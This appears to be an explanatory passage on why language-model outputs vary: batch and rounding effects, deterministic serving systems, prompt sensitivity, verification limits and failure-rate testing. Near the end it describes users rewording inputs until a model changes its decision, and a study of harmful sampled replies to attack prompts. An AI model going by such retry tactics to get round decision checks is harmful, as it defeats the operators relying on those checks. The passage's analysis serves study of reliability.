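This is strong evidence for the explanation, because changing only the order of addition removed all the variation. But the experiment used one prompt, and both birthplaces are correct. Xin and colleagues tested whether the server's load also changes answers that matter. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test set, at temperature 0 and under three levels of load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the wording changed on 484 problems and the final answer on 16.

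Qwen3-30B-A3B got between 93.7% and 94.0% of the problems right at every load, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The load's effect on individual answers therefore barely shows in the overall scores.

### How hardware and number formats change the odds

We can estimate how often texts diverge from the logit margin, the gap between the two highest-scoring next tokens. Call the margin g, and let Δ be the amount by which a change of hardware shifts it. The chosen token changes if the shift is larger than the margin and goes in the wrong direction, which happens about half the time. Cooper and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of a change at each token as

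p = ½ × E[ P(g < |Δ|) ]

where E is the average over shifts. The probability of at least one change in a text of L tokens is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

In tests on three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the typical margin between the logits of the top two tokens was at least 4, which makes the top token more than 50 times as probable as the runner-up. But about 1% of margins were below 0.1, and for small thresholds, the share of margins below the threshold was roughly proportional to it. Moving from one type of GPU to another shifted the margin by a median of 0.063 in BF16. If about 0.6% of margins are smaller than that, p, the chance of diverging at each token, is about 0.003. A text of 300 tokens then has roughly a 60% chance of diverging, and one of 1,000 tokens about a 95% chance.

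This simple calculation fits the experiments fairly well. Using the full range of margins and shifts, Cooper and colleagues predicted divergence rates typically about 1.5 times the measured ones. With the same model, prompts and software, between 31% and 100% of problems gave different greedy texts on at least two of three types of Nvidia GPU (the A100, L40S and H100). Even on a single GPU, changing only the make-up of the batches caused between 6% and 25% of comparisons to differ in ten of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark.

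The calculation also shows that more precise arithmetic reduces the number of tokens that change, but never to zero. If the shifts become ten times smaller, about a tenth as many tokens change.

Yuan and colleagues had earlier compared number formats across 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights, answer 500 competition problems at temperature 0. More than 90% of its answers diverged between at least some set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

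In their most quoted result, the same model's accuracy varied by up to 9% between set-ups. This was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so one answer changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. On the 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 percentage point. The effect on length is harder to dismiss. On AIME, the length of the reasoning model's answer to the same problem varied with a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, compared with about 210 for a similar model that doesn't reason at length first. A longer text has more near-ties, and more text after the first one in which the answers can diverge.

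FP32 takes about twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. LayerCast kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32.

Cooper and colleagues go further and fix the order of addition. Their system, ReproFuse, also avoids the GPU's specialised matrix units, because these round differently from one generation of chips to the next. The outputs matched across all three GPUs in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the outputs for one problem diverged at a single exact tie, though the final answer was the same. Cooper and colleagues traced the divergence to a kernel that ReproFuse doesn't replace.

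### Servers that give the same output at any load

A server is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output bits regardless of which other requests the server processes with it. In the formula, changing B then does not change y. The kernels from Thinking Machines achieved this but slowed the server down. A test that took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, a widely used serving program, took 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant version. Both vLLM and its competitor SGLang have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea.

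Part of the demand comes from reinforcement learning, in which one program generates answers and another recalculates their probabilities to update the model. If the two programs round differently, the update uses slightly wrong probabilities. In one training test by Xin and colleagues, the average reward with ordinary kernels fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps. With matching kernels, training stayed stable and the reward reached 0.843.

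Three systems from 2026 try to make determinism cheaper, each in a different way.

LLM-42, from January, lets the server generate tokens the usual fast way and checks them afterwards. The check runs the model again on a group of recent tokens, always with the same batch shape and therefore the same order of addition. If all the tokens match, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, uses the token from the check at that point and continues from there. It also replaces its stored intermediate values with those from the check, because rounding differences could affect later tokens even when all the current ones match.

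A customer can request this check for only some calls. Gond and colleagues tested a server handling 11 requests, only one of which needed to be deterministic. SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all 11, reducing total throughput from 931 tokens per second to 415. With LLM-42, total throughput was 911 tokens per second.

CoRun, from August, processes each new prompt alone, then generates text in batches of a size fixed in advance, filling any empty places with dummy requests. This works because most fast kernels treat every position in a batch alike as long as the batch size stays the same. Zhao and colleagues report 15% to 324% higher throughput than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

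CoRun suits large jobs better than quiet servers, where most of the computation for a single user's request would go to dummies filling the batch. The experiment tested determinism on only 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most eight output tokens per prompt. At the rates of divergence described above, a test this short could easily miss a rare failure. The guarantee therefore depends mainly on a proof, which assumes that the kernels behave as described.

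Detent, the system that Xin and colleagues presented in November, builds on the fact that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. But the serving software chooses the kernel and its settings based on the batch. Detent analyses this selection program and finds the smallest set of values it has to fix so that the batch can't influence the choice. For the attention kernel on Llama-3.1-70B, three values are enough. Detent then tests different settings for them on typical traffic and keeps the fastest combination, which is the T in the formula.

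With settings tuned to the traffic, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as an ordinary server. The built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Detent's answers to the GSM8K problems were about as accurate as those of SGLang's deterministic mode. Its text was identical at the two higher loads but could differ at the lowest load, because it used different settings there. The main drawback is that an operator has to predict the traffic. In the worst case, Detent took more than four times as long on long documents with settings tuned for short chats as it did with settings tuned for those documents.

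These systems have largely answered the objection that determinism is too slow for everyday use, but they remove only the influence of B. Neither CoRun nor Detent guarantees the same output if the GPU type or the number of GPUs sharing the model changes, and changing Detent's T can also change the text. An operator who advertises "deterministic inference" should therefore say which other inputs must stay the same.

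### Sampling can be deterministic too

Even at temperature 1, the email sorter produces the same labels on every run if the seed and the logits are fixed, and this also holds for longer texts. "Temperature above 0" therefore doesn't mean "random", though people often use the terms interchangeably.

One seed isn't enough for a shared server. If a single generator supplies numbers to the requests in a batch in turn, then when another user's request finishes and the rest move up a place, each receives a number that would have gone to another request. CoRun therefore gives each request its own generator, which moves with the request.

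SGLang has a sampling method that doesn't depend on the request's place. It uses a hash function to calculate a noise value for each token from the seed, adds the noise to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise has the form −ln(−ln v), where v is a number between 0 and 1, which makes the chance of picking each token exactly equal to its softmax probability.

For the kettle email, suppose the hash gives v = 0.5 for "refund", 0.9 for "complaint" and 0.3 for "other". The noise values are then 0.37, 2.25 and −0.19. Adding them to the logits of 2, 1 and 0 gives 2.37, 3.25 and −0.19, so the label is "complaint". This seed gives "complaint" on every run, although about 67% of seeds would give "refund".

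Xin and colleagues tested seeded sampling at temperature 1 on three models, with 512 outputs from each. Every output stayed identical bit for bit when they changed the other requests in the batch and the contents of the cache. In the same study, seeded outputs from SGLang's deterministic mode changed in all 20 tests in which one neighbouring request used greedy decoding or a different sampling method.

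So a call at temperature 1 can be deterministic, and a call at temperature 0 on an ordinary server often isn't.

### What a customer can hold fixed

Customers of a commercial service control much less than someone who runs the server, and providers have been removing some of the controls customers had.

OpenAI introduced a seed setting in November 2023 to make outputs more consistent. *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes this as a "best effort", without a guarantee. Each response also carried a fingerprint that identified the current combination of weights, infrastructure and settings, which OpenAI expected to update a few times a year. Customers could use the fingerprint to notice a change in M or D, but not to prevent one.

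In the guide's own example, five simultaneous requests for a short news item about a journey to Mars produced four different texts, even with the same seed, temperature 0 and the same fingerprint. The guide attributes this to the "inherent non-determinism of our models". Batch effects in the servers are a more likely cause, since the weights are the same for every request, but OpenAI didn't publish enough detail to confirm this.

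OpenAI has since archived the guide. In a thread on its developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that the seed setting is missing from the newer Responses interface and marked as deprecated in the older Chat Completions interface. Another user suggests setting top_p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, to 0.000001. This leaves only the top token, so it works like temperature 0 and has the same problem with near-ties.

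Other companies still offer a seed, with similar warnings. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes repeatable output as a best effort, without a guarantee. Cohere tells developers that the same seed will produce the same tokens in consecutive requests, but warns that model updates may change them.

Anthropic has gradually restricted the temperature setting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) accepted temperature or top_p, but not both. According to a developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected any value other than the default. For the current Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top_p and top_k, because some values cause an error. The guide's list of basic settings includes no seed.

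OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, ignores these settings for Claude Sonnet 5, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A program that sets the temperature to 0 will therefore run without an error to alert its developer, who may wrongly believe that it uses greedy decoding.

Developers can still choose some things on Claude Fable 5.2, including the model name, the prompt and an "effort" level that controls how deeply the model thinks. As on Claude Opus 5.5, they can't turn thinking off, and the extra text creates more chances for the model to pick a different token on another run when two are nearly tied.

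The table compares such a customer with someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

| Input | Customer of a commercial service | Operator of their own server |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (x) | Can fix their own text, but not what the provider adds | Can fix all of it |
| Seed (s) | Depends on the provider, and usually without a guarantee | Can fix it for each request |
| Model (M) | Can choose a name, but some providers update the model behind it | Can keep the same files |
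| Deployment (D) | Can't fix it | Can keep the same hardware and software |
| Kernel settings (T) | Can't fix them | Can fix them |
| Batch state (B) | Can't fix it or see it | Can remove its influence with a batch-invariant server |

An operator can make a model call as deterministic as a calculator function, with a modest loss of speed. The call isn't deterministic for the customer, but a short output such as a label will usually repeat, because most emails aren't near-ties and small differences in the model's thinking often lead to the same label.

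If the company with the email sorter only needs identical emails to get identical labels, it can simply store each email's label and reuse it when the same text arrives again. The sorter as a whole then repeats its answers whatever happens on the provider's servers, although the first label for a borderline email may still depend on how busy those servers were at the time.

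## How far can a tiny change of input move a deterministic model's output?

Storing labels only helps when exactly the same email arrives again. If another customer writes that a kettle arrived "damaged" instead of "broken", that email is a new input. Determinism only means that the same input always produces the same output, so it guarantees nothing about the new email's label.

Deterministic systems differ in how much their output changes when the input changes slightly. In a unit converter, going from 100 miles to 100.001 moves the result by less than two metres, so anyone who knows one answer can closely estimate the other. In a cryptographic hash, capitalising one letter of the input changes almost the whole output string. In a language model, most small changes make no visible difference, but a few lead to a different text.

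### A near-tie, step by step

Suppose a model is drafting a reply with greedy decoding and has written "We are sorry that your kettle arrived broken. We". The two highest-scoring next tokens are "will", with a logit of 10.000, and "can", with 9.999. The model picks "will" and completes the sentence as "We will refund the full price today."

Suppose the customer had left out a comma, and this raises the logit of "can" by 0.002, to 10.001, without changing the logit of "will". Greedy decoding now picks "can", and the reply becomes "We can send you a new kettle." From this point the two runs differ by a whole word, which can move later logits by far more than 0.002.

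As with rounding errors, only a change in the gap matters. Adding 0.002 to both logits would leave the reply as it was.

Sampling with a fixed seed also has thresholds, but in different places. If these two tokens share all the probability, "will" has a 50.025% chance before the disturbance and 49.975% after it. The program picks "will" if its random draw is below that probability, so the choice changes only if the draw falls between those two values, which happens about once in 2,000 times. But a draw can land close to a threshold even when one token is much more likely than the others.

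In practice, near-ties are often exact ties. In the BF16 format, numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so the computer would store both 10.000 and 9.999 as 10, and a tie-breaking rule would choose the word. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the small model TinyLlama in two different 16-bit formats and compared the texts. Where the texts diverged, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and about half of these gaps were exactly zero. In the texts that agreed, the median gap at comparable positions was 5.9. The rounding error accumulated over the model's 22 layers was much the same in both groups, so its size didn't explain which tokens changed.

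Most gaps between the two most likely next tokens are wide, as Cooper and colleagues found, and even a near-tie often leaves the text unchanged. *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026) studies a way to generate text faster by checking several guessed tokens at once, which slightly changes the rounding. Every text that diverged did so at a gap of 0.023 or less. About 1.1% of gaps were that small, or roughly one per 100-token text, but only 45 of the 300 prompts ever produced a different text.

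### What rounding does to very small changes

A model begins by turning each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). A user can only swap one token for another, but a researcher can change the embedding itself by a tiny amount. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, did this to measure how strongly a model amplifies small changes. They use a directional condition number:

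κ(x, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε, as ε → 0

Here x is the embedding, v is a direction of length 1, and ε is the size of the step in that direction. f gives the model's last internal state before it computes the logits, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the difference. If κ is 600, a tiny step in the embedding moves that internal state 600 times as far. For the prompt "The capital of France is", κ in the most sensitive direction should be about 615.

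On a computer, the input change ε can't be made arbitrarily small, because numbers have limited precision. Islam and colleagues found that the model's response depends on the size of the change, and they distinguish three regimes.

- **Constant:** rounding removes the step completely, and the output is identical bit for bit. In one test, this held for steps up to roughly 10⁻¹⁰ in each of 4,096 directions.
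- **Chaotic:** the step is just large enough to survive rounding. It changes some last digits, later layers amplify the differences, and the result has little to do with the direction of the step.
- **Signal-dominated:** the step is large enough, for example 0.1, to outweigh the rounding errors. Sensitive directions then amplify it more than others, as the mathematics predicts.

The same pattern appeared in BF16, FP32 and the still more precise FP64. A more precise format only moved the boundaries towards smaller steps.

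Islam and colleagues made their main measurements in FP32. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 100 from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model, on ten prompts from each set. For every prompt, they moved the embedding in a series of tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the size of the step.

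The median result was 0 for both models on both sets of prompts, while the means ranged from about 263,000 to 8.8 million. A median of 0 and such large means are consistent with most steps doing nothing and a rare one causing a jump. If one step of 10⁻¹⁰ moves the internal state by 0.0001, the ratio of movement to step size is a million, even though the movement itself is small.

The means are therefore less alarming than they sound. The largest change in the internal state over a whole series of steps ranged from 0.0001 to 0.015, depending on the model and the prompts. The gap between the top two logits averaged between 0.54 and 0.98, and for three of the four combinations of model and prompts, its smallest value matched its average to four decimal places. Changes this small would rarely affect the next token.

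Islam and colleagues adjusted the embedding of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had almost equal logits. They then moved it across a fine grid, up to 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions, in steps of 10⁻¹⁰, and recorded the top token at each point. The grid broke up into about 800 separate patches. Between 15% and 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, so knowing the top token at one point was not enough to safely predict it at the next. A straight border between the two tokens would have separated fewer than 1% of neighbouring points.

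This experiment shows how irregular the border is, but not how often a model comes near one. The top token for this prompt normally has a clear lead. A change of 10⁻¹⁰ is also too small to type, so the steps resemble rounding differences between machines more than edits to a prompt. Islam and colleagues suggest that such effects explain failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of several cooperating models, but they did not test any such system.

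Another of their results shows that the irregularity comes from rounding, which makes the computed function rough even though the mathematical function is fairly smooth at this scale. A single measurement in the most sensitive direction gave a κ above 900, compared with the theoretical 615. Averaging about 100 runs with slightly different embeddings brought it down to about 600.

### Is this chaos?

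In a chaotic system such as the doubling rule, the Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast small differences grow:

d(t) ≈ d₀ e^(λt)

Here d₀ is the initial difference and d(t) is the difference after t steps. The doubling rule has a λ of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a model had a λ of 0.1 per token, the difference between two runs would double about every seven tokens. A negative λ means differences shrink.

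Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tried to measure λ for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out a chain of thought before it answers. They used greedy decoding, so each run was deterministic. They shifted a prompt's embedding by about 0.0004 in random directions and let the model continue from each version. After every token, they measured the angle between the runs' internal states over a sliding window of 16 tokens. They then fitted the exponential formula to the result.

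The formula fitted poorly. In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same tokens, and the difference between their internal states could shrink. Then one token differed, and the runs diverged suddenly. Jaca and colleagues therefore also recorded how many tokens the model generated before the first difference.

They also varied the length of the model's context window. When the window held only the latest token, the nudge could not spread and the runs never diverged. With a medium window, the nudged prompt often left the window before any token had changed, so both runs then had identical input and stayed identical. With long windows the runs did diverge, but late. The runs diverge only if the nudge is still in the window when the top candidates for the next token are close enough to tied for it to change the choice.

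Within a single step of the calculation, the model's response was much more regular. In the middle layers, doubling the nudge almost exactly doubled its effect, except when the nudge was so small that rounding hid its effect. This matches the signal-dominated regime that Islam and colleagues found in other models.

Strictly speaking, a language model on a computer can't be chaotic. Chaos requires starting points that are arbitrarily close together and paths that never settle into a cycle, and a computer's finite number of states rules out both. The DeepSeek model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and the experiment used a window of 3,096, so there are roughly 10¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible windows. If each next token depends only on the current window, greedy decoding must eventually reach a window that has already occurred, and the output will then repeat forever.

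This objection applies equally to a computer weather simulation, and meteorologists still find the word useful. A more practical problem is that λ doesn't describe the model's behaviour very well. In a standard chaotic system, λ estimates how long a forecast will stay accurate. In this model, the difference stays hidden for a time that depends on where the near-ties are. Jaca and colleagues write that discrete tokens prevent a robust estimate of λ, and they present their results as signatures of chaos.

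The text also doesn't fit Werndl's definition of chaos, because its distant past stays relevant, so "sensitive" is a safer description than "chaotic". A prompt that asks for a review of interstellar propulsion still shapes the answer's last paragraph, as long as the prompt remains in the context window. Jaca and colleagues chose nudges small enough to keep the runs on topic. An observer may be unable to predict the 500th token and still be quite sure that the text will mention rockets.

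### Changes that people make

Replacing "broken" with "damaged" changes a whole token's embedding, which is a far larger step than any nudge in these experiments, even though it seems small to a reader. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, as *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) recounts. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) still found differences of up to 30 points from changing the separator between the worked examples in a prompt.

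Part of this sensitivity comes from the marking. If a program accepts only answers in one exact form, a model loses marks when a new prompt leads it to phrase a correct answer differently. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt. Under rigid marking, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

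That conclusion is convincing for average scores but less so for individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark a sample of answers as right or wrong, and for 27% of the questions the verdict was not the same across all 12 prompts.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword questions, used automatic checks to remove versions whose meaning had shifted, and gave the rest to 13 models with greedy decoding. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points. But for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across the different wordings. One small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA by both verdicts, even though they disagreed on 23% of the questions, because the gains and losses cancelled out.

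GPT-4.1 was steadier, though its verdicts still disagreed on 3% of school mathematics problems and 14% of the obscure factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. These figures may be slightly too high. Human annotators agreed that the rewordings asked exactly the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, so a few questions may have changed meaning. A commercial service can also give different answers to identical requests even with greedy decoding, so a few of GPT-4.1's changes may have come from the servers rather than the rewording.

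More recent models show the same pattern. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put meaningless made-up words in front of test questions. They used temperature 1, so they asked each question 20 times with and without the extra words, and corrected for the variation expected from sampling alone. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four tests. But on the worst-affected tenth of questions in one science test, its chance of answering correctly fell by about 12 points, compared with 53 points for Mistral Large 3.

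It would be hard to guess beforehand which questions these are. A question that caused problems for one model was no more likely than chance to cause the same problems for another. Answers tended to change somewhat more on questions where a model was already unsure, which fits the idea of a near-tie, but the model's uncertainty did not predict whether the extra words would help or hurt.

How far the output moves also depends on the kind of change. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used puzzles about which object is in front of which. Reordering the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Also rewriting the statements, while keeping the answer the same, lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. When the researchers added distracting statements, GPT-5-mini's answers changed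 from right to wrong on 14.8% of the puzzles and from wrong to right on 14.6%.

Letting a model reason before it answers usually helps, but not always. Faghih et al. and Zhang et al. both found that reasoning made answers more stable, but not fully stable. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the opposite for typing errors. On clean text, GPT-5.4 was about equally accurate with and without its thinking mode. With thinking on, it lost 14.7 points when the prompts contained simulated keyboard slips, the largest loss of any leading model in the comparison. Each sample had only 100 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

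### Different words, same answer

A change in the output's wording often leaves the useful part of the output unchanged. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) compared several ways of running a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, that differ only in rounding. Between 60% and 69% of its answers changed somewhere in the first 128 tokens. But among 192 changed answers to multiple-choice science questions, the chosen letter differed in only two. In one case, after the words "to the time when the speed", the model wrote "changes" instead of "is".

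The effect depends on the task. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between number formats, 26% of its programs stayed the same token for token, but 98% gave the same test results. On school mathematics problems, the same switch changed whether the final answer was correct in 19% of cases. Programs can be written differently and still do the same thing, but a wrong number early in a calculation usually makes the later steps wrong.

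Texts that diverge can also converge again. *Text Speeding Itself Up* found that two thirds of the diverging texts later shared a run of at least eight tokens with the original.

### Which uses are exposed

Small input changes matter least to someone who uses only the totals, such as the manager who staffs the refund desk, as long as about the same number of emails switch in each direction. Short labels are also fairly safe when one label scores well above the others, and so is code that someone tests before using it.

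Decisions about single borderline cases are much more exposed. Two customers with the same broken kettle may get different labels because one of them mentioned the weather, and a perfectly deterministic sorter will repeat that difference every time. Accuracy on a test set won't reveal the problem if the errors cancel out. (How much testing can establish about new inputs is a separate question.)

Long answers are also vulnerable to tiny changes, especially where many wordings would do. Khan and R found that small gaps were about twice as common in explanations of science questions as in step-by-step arithmetic. One of their rounding changes altered more than 70% of the explanations but 41% of the arithmetic. Anyone who compares such texts word for word, for example to audit a decision, should expect meaningless differences.

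In an agent loop, the changed token may select an action, such as paying a refund, and every later step starts from the result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent should treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike. They measure this by dividing the agent's success rate on reworded tasks by its rate on the originals, capped at 1. The measure detects a general decline but misses new failures if new successes offset them. An agent that succeeded on one half of its tasks before the rewording and on the other half afterwards would get a perfect score.

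Sensitivity to wording is also a weakness when someone can try again. Faghih and colleagues found that models that failed a question as originally worded often answered at least one rewording correctly. A customer can exploit the same effect by rewording an email until the sorter labels it "refund" instead of "complaint". If each rewording had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of seven would work slightly more than half the time. Determinism would help the customer, because a wording that worked once would work again.

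## What can be known about a model call before it is run?

Suppose the company with the email sorter also wants a language model to write replies to its customers. Before the model receives the first email, the company might want to know the exact text of the reply. It might want a guarantee that no reply will ever promise more than the purchase price, or a rate, such as how many replies in a thousand will contain a serious mistake. Or it might want to know what result the system will reach, such as whether the customer will end up with a working kettle, however many messages that takes.

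Someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. An insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn down next year but not which ones, and a chess fan may know who will win a game without knowing any of the moves. For a model call, the exact text is usually the hardest to know in advance, and the rate of an outcome over many calls is the easiest.

### The exact output

Running a copy of a deterministic model reveals its output, so an engineer might suggest running it first whenever predictability is a concern. This is often good advice for a single email. The company can generate the reply, have a clerk check it, and send it only if it passes.

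But a run shows the output for only one input, and the company can't run the model on emails it hasn't received yet. The first run also predicts the second only if their outputs match, which a customer of a commercial service can't count on.

A trial run of the model uses as many resources as a real run, which can be a lot for an agent loop. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that an unsuccessful run may use considerable time, tokens and computing power before anyone knows that it has failed. A loop can also act on the world, so a trial run could pay a real refund. A developer can disconnect the payment system for the trial, but then the model receives different results than it would in real use and may choose different actions.

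A shortcut that predicted the output with less computation than running the model would avoid some of these drawbacks. Stephen Wolfram has argued that neural networks rely on computationally irreducible processes, which have no such shortcut. Nobody has proved this for a trained language model. Proofs that no shortcut exists are among the hardest in computer science, and failing to find a shortcut doesn't show that there is none.

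Many servers already use a partial shortcut, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses at once. This saves time only because the small model is often right, so at least some of the large model's tokens can be predicted with much less computation. But the large model still has to correct the small one every few words. Without those corrections, a small model with a 99% chance of matching each token would reproduce a whole 300-token reply only about 5% of the time.

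A coarser output is easier to predict. The company could train a small classifier on 10,000 emails that the sorter has already labelled, and it would probably predict most new labels correctly. Borderline emails would still be hard to predict, because a tiny difference in wording can change their label.

### Guaranteed properties

A guarantee has to cover every permitted input, including those nobody has tried. People sometimes argue that such a guarantee is impossible for AI because of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. He proved that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

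The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose we had a checker that could determine whether any given program will ever output "refund". Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P with its output hidden, then outputs "refund" if P stops. The new program outputs "refund" exactly when P stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any given program stops. No algorithm can do that, so the checker can't exist.

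Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to a model call, because the argument needs programs that might run forever. Each token takes a limited amount of computation, and the call ends when it reaches its maximum length, if not before. The prompt also has a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible inputs, and someone with unlimited time could check them all. The theorem does apply to agent loops as a class if they have no limit on steps or storage, because such loops can in principle carry out any computation. Even then, it rules out only a method that works for every program, and someone may still be able to prove something about a particular one.

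A model usually has too many possible inputs to check one by one in practice. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a property, avoids this problem by reasoning about whole ranges of inputs at once. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1), and x can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. Its output must then be between 0.8 and 1.2. A verifier computes such bounds for each layer of the network in turn. If the lowest possible score for "refund" is still above the highest possible score for "complaint", the verifier has proved that "refund" scores higher than "complaint" for every input in the range.

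The bounds often become too loose to prove anything. If a network computes x − x and x can vary over a range 0.2 wide, the result is always 0, but a verifier that uses only the range of each term computes bounds of −0.2 and 0.2. It can tighten the bounds by treating each neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, but 300 neurons can give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for networks with this common type of neuron, so no known method is fast in every case.

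Verification can work well on small networks. A program called Reluplex proved properties of experimental networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. One proof guaranteed that the network would not advise "clear of conflict" anywhere in a region of possible situations where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

Later verifiers have handled image classifiers with millions of weights, and in a few cases more than 100 million. But they usually prove something much narrower, that one picture keeps its label if its pixels change slightly. Shi and colleagues (2020) verified text sentiment classifiers with up to three layers, allowing small changes to the embeddings of one or two words. By comparison, Qwen3-235B, the model that produced 80 different texts about Richard Feynman, has 94 layers and 235 billion weights.

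Even a much faster verifier would need a precise statement to prove. "The aircraft is straight ahead" can be written as a condition on a few numbers, but nobody has a formula for which sequences of tokens amount to promising a customer too much money. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also fail for the program that runs, because the program rounds its numbers.

The most useful guarantees about language models come from ordinary code around the network. A program can force a reply into a fixed format by setting the probability of every token that would break the format to zero before picking the next one. This works whatever the network's weights are, unless the reply reaches its length limit before it is complete. A payment program that rejects any refund above the purchase price guarantees that limit without anyone having to understand the model. The model can still make wrong decisions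 within these limits, such as approving a refund that isn't owed.

### Rates over many inputs

Suppose the company tests its reply writer on 1,000 past emails and finds no serious mistakes. If p is the true rate of serious mistakes and the tests are independent, the probability of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If the true rate were above 0.3%, the company would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more mistakes. It can therefore use 0.3% as an upper bound with 95% confidence.

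Over a million replies, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 serious mistakes. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests aren't enough to establish that. With no failures in n tests, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n, so the company would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the new emails resemble the tested ones. Suppose 1% of future emails are in Portuguese, the test set contained no Portuguese, and the model gets every Portuguese reply badly wrong. The company would see 10,000 serious mistakes in a million replies, more than three times the supposed maximum. The assumption also fails when a customer keeps rewording an email until the model offers a refund, because that customer is searching for failures.

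The number of tests can also be misleading. Sending one email to a deterministic model 1,000 times is a single test, and sending 1,000 almost identical complaints about kettles isn't much better. The bound also depends on reviewers noticing the mistakes. If they catch only half of them, it doubles to about 0.6%.

A tester can measure a rate without a theory of how the model works, so rates are the most widely available kind of advance knowledge. Measuring one takes far more tests than people tend to expect, and using it to predict requires a reason to think that next month's inputs will be like last month's.

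### Does testing one greedy output hide failures?

If the model samples its replies, testers also have to decide how many replies to examine for each prompt. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that looking at a single greedy output gives a false sense of safety. Let q be the probability that one sampled reply to a particular prompt is harmful. If the greedy reply is harmless, a tester who sees nothing else will put the risk at zero, however large q is. But someone who draws k replies will see at least one harmful reply with probability

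1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

For q = 1% and k = 16, this is about 15%. In one of their examples, the greedy reply to a prompt was safe, but 3 of 16 replies were harmful.

The same formula gives the 0.3% bound, and the argument is correct. If customers will receive sampled replies, or can press a button to get another, the company should also test the model by sampling its replies.

The paper's main figures are much weaker evidence, because they compare one attempt with eight. The paper reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill gave a harmful greedy reply to 3% of attack prompts, and at least one harmful reply in eight samples to 28%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a greedy test misses 89% of the risk. But if every sampled reply had a 4% chance of being harmful, at least one of eight would be harmful about 28% of the time. The risk from a single sample could therefore be as low as 4%, barely above the greedy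 figure, or as high as 28%, if the same prompts produced harmful replies every time. We would need the single-sample rate to tell how much of the gap comes from sampling and how much from the seven extra attempts.

A more basic problem is that neither the table with these figures nor the main table on reasoning can count as a measurement of the models it names. The first table's caption refers to "our simulations", and the second's refers to "simulated values".

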